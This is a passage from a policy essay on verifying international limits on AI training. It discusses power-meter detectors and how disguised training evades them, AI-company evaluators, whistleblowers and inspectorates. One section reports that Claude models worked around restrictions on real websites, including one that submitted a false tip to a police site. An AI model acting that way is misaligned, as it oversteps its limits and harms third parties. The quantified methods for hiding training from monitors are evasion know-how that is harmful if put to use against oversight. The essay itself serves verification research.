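and multiplied the results together as the day went on. A very ordinary period, with p = 0.5, gives 0.71 and makes the total smaller. A suspicious one, with p = 0.01, gives 5, and five of those in a row would bring the total from 1 to 3,125. The alarm goes off at 1,000. If nothing is hidden and the periods are independent, the total has at most one chance in a thousand of ever getting that high. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, it did so three times.

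Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the others, because in 25 runs the evidence didn't grow on average and the test could have continued for months without an alarm.

This disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each piece of data. In experiments on a real chip, training a model to the same standard took 93% more compute. A second version took 267% more and hid the training less well. Inspectors would have caught every run within six hours. A developer would therefore prefer the first version, and could reduce the extra compute to 81% by adjusting the training settings. These figures come from a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than leading models, and the extra compute needed at full scale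 could be quite different.

The methods of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp measured on a real H200 GPU cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

If the 93% overhead held for the earlier example of 10,000 H100s training for 100 days, the operator would need 193 days or almost twice as many chips. That might ruin the plans of a company racing its competitors, but a government would probably accept it. If better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year, about four and a half months of progress would offset the extra compute the disguise requires. A run at the limit in MIRI's proposed ban takes the same 10,000 chips only three days, so the disguise would extend it to less than six.

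Smoothing a cluster's power use may disguise training with a much smaller loss of performance. Data centres have a legitimate reason to do it, because large swings in power use can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), written by a company about its own training clusters, reports that smoothing software completely removed the pulses of training from a cluster's power use and reduced performance by less than 3%. Kimpson and colleagues included forms of smoothing among their simulated disguises and still detected every run, but nobody has tried their tracker on a cluster like this one.

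They did not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, but they suggest that inspectors could respond to it by putting a meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm would still be present. Moving the meter wouldn't help if software had already made the chips' power use steady. Inspectors could ask an operator to explain an unusually flat load, but honest operators will increasingly have one too. Until someone tests detection on clusters with smoothed power use, the claim that hiding from a building's meter is expensive remains doubtful.

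### Comparing a chip with its permitted work

The detectors described so far need a description of what training looks like, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. In November, Kimpson instead tried recording only what the operator was allowed to do and treating everything else as suspicious.

His permitted work consisted of an H200 processing prompts, generating answers and idling. He divided the current into five-second pieces and described each with 25 numbers, such as how much of the variation occurred at different frequencies. He then compared new pieces with those recorded during permitted work using an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. It gives a high score to a piece that is separated from the rest after very few splits, because such a piece is unlike the others. He used separate recordings of permitted work to set how high a score counted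 as unusual. A new piece started every second, and the monitor raised an alarm when at least three of five successive pieces were unusual.

Kimpson tested the monitor by hiding short periods of training among the permitted inference. It caught all 188 periods that he scored, including some that lasted only about five seconds, with a typical delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began, and he counted those as caught. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

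That is an impressive result for a detector that had never been given an example of training. But the test used only one chip, running a model with 168 million weights, and the disguises weren't designed to defeat this monitor. They also didn't include the kind that had been hardest to detect in the June and September studies. The lowest score from hidden training was 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629, so a slightly better disguise might go undetected.

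The method also needs a complete list of what a chip is allowed to do. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the recordings, the monitor marked all of it as suspicious. With recordings from only one day, it marked 29% of permitted answer generation on other days. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models and change its software every week, so inspectors would have to keep making new recordings.

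A corrupted reference recording can make the monitor miss hidden training without causing false alarms that would warn the inspectors. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they know is training.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary scientific and other non-AI jobs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Under an agreement that required operators to declare everything, those alarms would be correct, and they would justify an investigation but would not yet prove hidden training.

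### Total energy sets only a loose limit

Inspectors could add up the energy a chip uses, instead of looking for a pattern, and work out how much computing it could have done. This would help account for the gap between declared work and total capacity, however the operator arranged the work. But the energy needed for one operation varies a great deal.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy used per operation on an A100 chip. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25, mostly because of differences in the precision of the numbers. The same electricity use could therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

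Even if inspectors could confirm the precision of the declared work, an operator could make that work use less energy and put the savings toward hidden work. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid extra work equal to 41% of the chip's declared capacity without making the chip's total energy use suspicious. They calculated that the true maximum could be as high as 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work at lower precision may run twice as fast.

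Inspectors could re-run the declared work to find out how much energy it should have used. Combined with several assumptions about the chip and the hidden work, this lowered the maximum to 5.9%. One assumption is that inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which they cannot yet measure reliably. Without the clock speed, re-running barely lowers the maximum, which stays at about 100%.

Even 5.9% would be too much for a strict agreement. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, which can perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed, the operator could hide

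0.059 × 7.7 × 10^25 ≈ 4.5 × 10^24 operations,

more than four times the limit in MIRI's proposed ban.

### One false alarm every nine hours, on 100,000 chips

A false alarm every 8.8 hours seems tolerable for one chip. If inspectors monitored 100,000 chips separately and each had the same rate, they would get

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

If an inspector needed ten minutes to look into each one, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. The built-in sensors that Rahman and Tajdari used would be no better. Their detector has a 3% error rate, so it would mislabel about 3,000 chips each time it checked 100,000 doing permitted work.

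The figure of 11,000 is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. By standard statistics, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 an hour across the site. Kimpson's alarm also came while the chip was idle. He monitored only 28 minutes of permitted inference during the test, with no alarms, so the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip. At that rate, a busy site with 100,000 chips would have 630,000 false alarms an hour.

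Inspectors would therefore have to consider the alarms together. At 11,000 alarms an hour, the site would average about 190 a minute. If the alarms were independent, that number would usually vary by about √190, or 14. A training run that started on 1,000 chips would add up to 1,000 alarms within seconds, and even one on 100 chips would add up to 100, about seven times the usual variation. Inspectors could ignore individual alarms and respond only when the total rose above, say, 275 in a minute, which would almost never happen by chance.

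But false alarms in a data centre may not be independent. A software update could change how every chip draws power, and a new customer could bring a kind of work that isn't in the recordings. Either might set off thousands of alarms at once and look much like the start of a training run. Kimpson's data can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because he had only one chip.

Inspectors can also pool evidence by measuring many chips with one meter. The October study's day-long test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, so inspectors with a single meter for the building would expect one false alarm roughly every three years. With 1,000 meters on separate groups of chips, they would expect one a day, which a small team could handle.

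A single meter for the whole building would be less likely to reveal a small run. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, the hidden run always used at least 20% of the site's AI power. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 20% is 20,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in about 35 hours. A run on 1,000 chips would take 29 days but use only 1% of the power, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't test whether the tracker could find a run that small. Meters on groups of a few hundred or a few thousand chips look like the best compromise. To set their thresholds, inspectors would first need weeks of readings from a large data centre that they knew had no hidden training, and no such recordings are public.

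## Auditors, resident evaluators and whistleblowers inside AI companies

The people who plan a training run know its purpose, which power meters can't show. They also know about unpublished results and changes in method. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, but a new algorithm may exist for months only in a few researchers' notes and conversations.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

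In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, in which it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though it had not yet doubled the pace. METR, a non-profit evaluator, also read a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says this version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

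Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which no instrument in a data centre could have shown.

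METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on a wider assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

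One useful fact was the date each unreleased model became available to most employees. Outsiders can see only the date a model goes on sale, and by then it may have been helping to build its successor for months. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and identify where they relied on redacted material, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A foreign government would have to do the same, and would have more reason to be suspicious.

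### Who chooses the evaluators, and on what terms

These arrangements go back to September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

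On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, though on narrower terms.

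OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR, Apollo Research and the non-profit laboratory Transluce assess its models and safeguards. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it trains. The table below compares the terms.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six staff, with internal tools, records and interviews | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
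| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks, with a handful of models and selected safety tests | no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
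| Goodfire at OpenAI | the inner workings of models in training | findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

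Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. By early December Apollo was complaining that its access was too narrow for a credible assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes).

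In every case the company picked its evaluator. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who comes in, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Payment is less of a concern than it would be for a financial auditor, because METR took no money for its assessment of Anthropic, only free use of the company's models, and Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, only computing, equipment and desks. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

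Before the assessment came out, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would often have to decline the audit. METR's November findings count somewhat against the charge of closeness, since they were less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public report. The team's size is harder to defend, because two and a half people can't follow everything that goes on in a company with thousands of staff.

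Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. A bank can't remove its supervisors, because the law gives them the right to be there. If an AI company withdrew access, evaluators might embarrass it by telling the public, but they couldn't force it to let them back in. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though that committee is part of the organisation being assessed. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

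The terms have at least improved. METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company neither did so nor made any redactions. A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had described a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so companies other than the two with resident teams have accepted some outside scrutiny.

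### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, will bring in more outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX originally promised to use independent auditors or evaluators without saying when. On 3 December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

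- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have little to check at first. They have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and a company that missed a date would not be breaking the law.

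Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with rules that the profession has refined over generations. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has no comparable rules. Companies seldom make structured, falsifiable claims about risk, and researchers haven't settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before there is anything definite to audit. A limit on training compute would be much easier to audit, because auditors could check the compute used against a specific number.

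### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Until outsiders have better access, most information about AI companies will come from the companies themselves. For example, Anthropic's unusually frank *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

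In one of these incidents, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic was willing to report its own failure, but it took weeks to notice its model's action on a police website, despite having complete access to its own records and a strong incentive to know what the model was doing. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents within 15 days wouldn't have helped, even if the tip had been serious enough to count, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

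A two-month delay would matter far more for a forbidden training run. In 60 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% of full speed can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. The two cases differ, though, because a company can overlook one web form among millions of automated actions but could hardly overlook 10,000 of its own chips. With a training run of that size, the risk is that the company would know and say nothing. We can't judge how likely that is from the police tip, because the only incidents anyone can count are those that companies found and chose to disclose, or that a victim noticed.

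### What protects an employee who talks

An employee who knows about a hidden run can save inspectors a great deal of work. On Parshall's figures, inspectors searching the United States for sites that share a meter with a larger business would have 235,000 customers to consider, and a credible tip could narrow that to one address. The Singapore police's case against three people accused of server fraud began with an anonymous tip.

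California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that it has broken the act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their response. The act would not protect an electrician who reported an unlisted hall of servers, because an electrician's job is not to assess or manage these risks. The state's general whistleblower law covers other employees too, but only if they reasonably suspect a breach of the law, and no American law forbids a large training run.

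European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. In November 2025 the Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The directive does not change national rules on classified information, so it would offer little protection to someone who exposed a military project.

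Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people whose shares in their employer are worth millions. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Rewards could offset some of that pressure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so a fine of $100 million would earn an informant at least $10 million. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rewards also attract people with weak or invented evidence, so a regime would need staff to sort the tips before it demanded entry to a building.

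### How many people would have to keep quiet

DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow, and the report on it credits about 200 people, some of them in data labelling and business roles. A team that copied published methods might need fewer people. A project that built its own data centre would need many more, though most of the builders wouldn't have to know what it was for.

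Suppose that N people know the secret, that each has a probability p of reporting it in any year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports it within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

The result for 200 people depends almost entirely on p.

| Chance that one person reports in a year | During a 100-day run | During a two-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 98% |
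| 0.1% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.0004% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The last row uses an estimate by the physicist David Grimes, who tried in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to show that very large conspiracies soon fail. He based it on three secrets that eventually came out, including the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. He put the chance of a leak at about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a plot involving hundreds of thousands of people would soon be exposed, but 2,500 people would have about a 95% chance of keeping a secret for five years. People who say that big conspiracies leak usually have in mind groups much smaller than the estimate supports.

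The figure probably understates the risk of exposure for a company with something to hide. Grimes counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, around 30,000 people, as possible sources, though far fewer knew about the programme. AI researchers have also been unusually willing to speak up. They can find another job within weeks, and many entered the field worried about its dangers. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. But signing a letter about risk in general takes less courage than revealing a particular secret, and estimates based on exposed secrets leave out secrets that were kept.

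A state can do much more to lower the chance that an insider talks. It can choose people who believe in the project, divide the work so that few of them understand it, and imprison anyone who talks. The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers largely hidden for more than fifteen years. When the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu gave his photographs to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him and he spent 18 years in prison. An AI researcher in a state programme would have to expect similar punishment. A treaty could offer whistleblowers asylum and a new identity, but they would first have to contact inspectors on networks that their own government might be watching, and then get out of the country with their families.

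The number of people who could report a violation (N) may also fall. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI agents eventually let 20 people do the work of 200, and each person has a 1% chance of reporting per year (p), the chance of at least one report over two years would drop from 98% to 33%. The agents might report wrongdoing themselves, but an operator planning to break a treaty would be unlikely to choose agents that did.

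### Asking people who haven't come forward

Inspectors can interview employees instead of waiting for one to come forward, and Baker and colleagues include interviews among their six layers of evidence. Interviews can reach people who would never approach an inspector but would find it hard to lie to one. Suppose 200 of a company's 5,000 employees know about a hidden run. If inspectors interview 100 employees chosen at random, they have a 98% chance of interviewing at least one who knows. But if only one in twenty of those who know would reveal it, the chance of learning about the run falls to 18%.

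Inspectors could improve on this by choosing the people most likely to know, such as the engineers who assign chips to jobs, and by asking several of them separately about the same week, since invented stories tend to differ in their details. Staff lists, travel records and job changes would help inspectors decide whom to ask. For example, if thirty specialists in large-scale training all left for an organisation with no declared chips, they would be good people to interview first.

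Under a hostile government, even a private conversation may be impossible to arrange. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone without Iraqi officials present, and to take people abroad with their families. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that his team had asked about 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and that all had insisted on having an official there. He suggested they might want proof that they had said nothing wrong. Their refusals were evidence of fear, since Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme to hide.

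### What an invited evaluator can't rule out

Transluce will publish a list of what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI refused. This is a valuable safeguard because it shows readers where the gaps are. But evaluators can only ask for things they have some reason to think exist. If a company kept a model off its internal lists and told only 50 people about it, the evaluators could get everything they requested and still never learn that the model existed.

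The ban on publishing results about internal-only models makes this worse. Powerful unreleased models would matter most under an agreement to limit training, and Transluce could study such a model without being allowed to tell the public what it found. METR had data on Anthropic's training compute, which is closer to what a verifier needs. But Anthropic supplied that data, and a company that wanted to hide a training run would leave it out of the figures it supplied as well.

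Evaluators could close part of this gap if they also had evidence that the company didn't control. If sealed servers, meters or chip records showed more computing than the projects staff described would need, evaluators could ask about the difference on specific dates and in specific buildings. To use this evidence, they would need a right to choose which records, rooms and people to see. The company would also have to face consequences for refusing, because under a voluntary arrangement it can refuse without any.

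A rival government would also care which country the evaluators come from. METR and the six companies in the White House Accord are all American. Chinese officials have no place in Anthropic's offices and no right to see the evidence it redacted, and American officials have no equivalent access to Chinese laboratories. A military programme in either country would have no resident evaluators unless a treaty required them.

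## Who would inspect, and what arms control shows about cheating

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside the companies. A government that suspects a rival will want more say in who inspects the rival's developers. It might trust a UN agency, its own inspectors under a deal between the United States and China, or staff from states that have no leading AI companies.

### Three possible inspectorates

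| Inspectorate | Who would trust it | Who would pay | How it could protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN-linked agency | many states, but the United States opposes new global bodies | member states, through their dues | confidential declarations and staff sworn to secrecy |
| United States and China inspecting each other | each government, because the inspectors are its own | each government for its own side | escorts, and equipment that both sides have examined |
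| States without leading AI companies | perhaps both rivals, if neither sees the staff as the other's allies | the states that volunteer, at least at first | inspectors whose countries have no AI leader to pass secrets to |

A UN agency could apply the same rules to every country and share its conclusions with all of them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by UN advisers, found that recent rules in the EU, the United States and China rely mostly on oversight bodies and on developers' reports about their own models, which cannot replace external verification. China already admits UN inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites, where they work alongside Chinese regulators, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent for AI.

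Funding could be as hard to secure as political support. The IAEA had to rebuild its safeguards in the 1990s on budgets that barely grew, and it now spends a little over €150 million a year on them from its regular budget. Cankaya and colleagues hope to keep the cost of monitoring equipment below 1% of the cost of the hardware. For the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, one percent would be about $6.3 billion, or $1.3 billion a year over five years. That is roughly seven times the IAEA's safeguards budget, and it doesn't include the cost of inspectors. Governments could make the chips' owners pay, but they would have to agree on that too.

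Countries can inspect each other without an international agency. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each government got its evidence from its own inspectors, whom it already trusted. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked what came out of its gates, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

The same people would look like spies to their hosts. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes two governments that want to keep talking about AI safety amid accusations of AI theft. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that enforceable binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and recommends that each country reduce the risks at home for its own reasons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds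 that neither government has a mature institution to run this kind of joint work. Mutual inspection can also lapse when relations worsen. American and Russian nuclear inspections under the New START treaty stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed.

The United States and China could start by developing verification equipment together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each took instruments to the other side's nuclear test site and measured an explosion there. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for rivals developing verification methods together. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures now, and wants countries with national AI institutes to pool their technical skills.

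*AI needs trust*, an article published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute five days after the Security Council's September meeting, argues for the third kind of inspectorate. According to the article, an inspector from a country with leading AI companies might go easy on them or use a visit to steal a competitor's methods. Australia has no such companies. The article acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead of running one.

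Its main precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When negotiators could not reach consensus in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. But the treaty has never entered into force, because several states, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it, and nobody can carry out its on-site inspections until it does. Its monitoring stations still work and have recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. An AI training run produces no such signal for the stations to detect.

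Australia would have to build most of the necessary expertise. It has an office that handles nuclear and chemical verification, and an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million over four years, but the institute has no explicit duty to verify anything. The article proposes that the two share a research programme, with voluntary trials at some of the country's 160 data centres. These trials could help whichever inspectorate governments chose. But in an agreement between the United States and China, each side would probably insist on having its own people on site, and neutral states would be more useful as hosts for shared equipment than as inspectors.

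### What an inspector might take home

An inspector who counts chips learns how much computing power a country has and where it is. Repeating a training run also exposes the weights, code and data, which could let a rival copy the model or find out what an army uses AI for. Even a list of the chips' locations is sensitive, because an enemy could use it in a war to choose which buildings to bomb.

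The Oxford Martin School's 2025 report calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it the main political obstacle to some agreements. It gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security services worked. He had some reason to worry. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq.

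Inspectors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that learns exactly how they test for dangerous abilities can train a model to pass those tests. Both sides therefore need a way to combine their data without showing it to each other.

Some recent AI chips, including the H100, already offer a feature called confidential computing. The chip processes data in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An inspector could run a secret test on an operator's secret model, and both would receive only the result. An article in Lawfare recommends such techniques for checking compliance with an AI treaty between the United States and China. But the protection has to hold against an owner with physical access to the chip, and such features have a poor security record.

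Oxford Martin School would therefore move the most sensitive checks to a neutral data centre, ideally in a third country:

1. The operator's machines produce hashes of their data and code as they work.
2. The operator brings the records to the neutral data centre, where both sides guard the doors and monitor the hardware.
3. Both sides review the programs before they run, although some of the test material may stay secret.
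4. The programs check that the records match the hashes and that the work complied with the rules.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Either side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device if somebody attacked the site. With several such centres in different countries, no host could threaten to close the only one.

A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, so a thousand answers add up to 125 bytes. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, more than a billion times as much, so nobody could steal it this way. But a single answer can reveal something valuable, such as whether a rival uses a particular training method, so the operator must be able to reject questions as well as limit the answers.

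For disputed cases, an Oxford Martin School report suggests adding human assessors, much as Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in controlled rooms. An assessor would see agreed parts of the data and report only whether those parts complied. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. In the extreme version, they would live in isolation for years, which the report describes as unworkable in most cases.

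Governments could keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspecting the chips would not expose anything else. They could also let a national regulator do the detailed inspection and have foreign inspectors check the regulator. Host governments would prefer this arrangement, but it offers little protection when the state itself is cheating.

No neutral data centre of this kind exists yet. The Oxford Martin School thinks construction could begin immediately, but acknowledges security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. It says AI verification depends heavily on whether such a centre can work.

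### Two attempts to say what rivals could check

The Oxford report adopts four pessimistic assumptions to avoid making verification look easier than it is. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work.

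Even under those assumptions, it finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Whether they could verify a particular agreement depends heavily on its type.

| Example of an agreement | Could states verify it now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | yes, with political limits | yes, with political limits |
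| Pool resources for a common goal | yes | yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | no | maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | no | yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | to a very limited extent | to a limited extent |

For data centres, the report describes separate monitoring devices as more promising than new features on AI chips. Engineers might design and install such devices within months, and could make them in older factories that both sides can inspect. By contrast, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

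Five years is a long time to prepare, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 7,800-fold in that time if algorithms became six times as efficient each year. The assumption about small sites also makes the report's own scheme harder to carry out, since every one of them would need trustworthy equipment. The scheme relies mainly on intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and they may find a large data centre but are likely to miss a small one. The report's optimism is therefore more convincing for declared data centres than for a whole country.

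The Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors come from China, the United States and other countries. The paper first draws on past cooperation to explore what the Chinese and US governments could verify together and what they could not. It then examines how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. For example, "no training run at this site exceeded 10^25 FLOP" is either true or false, whereas "develop AI safely" is too vague for an inspector to check. The paper also discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary.

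Most of the methods covered so far seem to fit one of these categories. Resident evaluators and interviews are forms of oversight, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs are forms of proof, and power meters and network taps are infrastructure. To check the claim about 10^25 FLOP, an inspector might interview the engineers, re-run parts of the declared work and compare the total with the building's power use.

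Another part of the paper covers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. The paper commits neither government to anything, and practical arrangements would require talks with officials and companies. But specialists from both countries have agreed on a description of the problem, which official negotiators have not yet done in public.

### The nuclear agency, tool by tool

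Politicians and AI executives often call for an "IAEA for AI", and critics usually reply that AI is too different from uranium. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools one by one instead of arguing about the agency as a whole. The agency compares what states report, what inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources, so it can use each to catch errors in the others.

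The feasibility ratings for the first three tools below are Krawec's. The other assessments draw on the evidence in earlier sections.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information on each country | news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments | high feasibility, since researchers need nobody's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the rules require | developers publish more about compute, incidents and audits | medium, since companies must be willing |
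| Itemised list of nuclear material at each site | confidential list of chips, memory, network and cooling equipment | low, until some body can demand it |
| Satellite images | search for undeclared data centres | well for large sites, badly for small ones |
| Seals and cameras | sealed racks and monitored doors | well for idle chips, less well for busy ones |
| Analysis of dust for traces of nuclear material | none | not at all |

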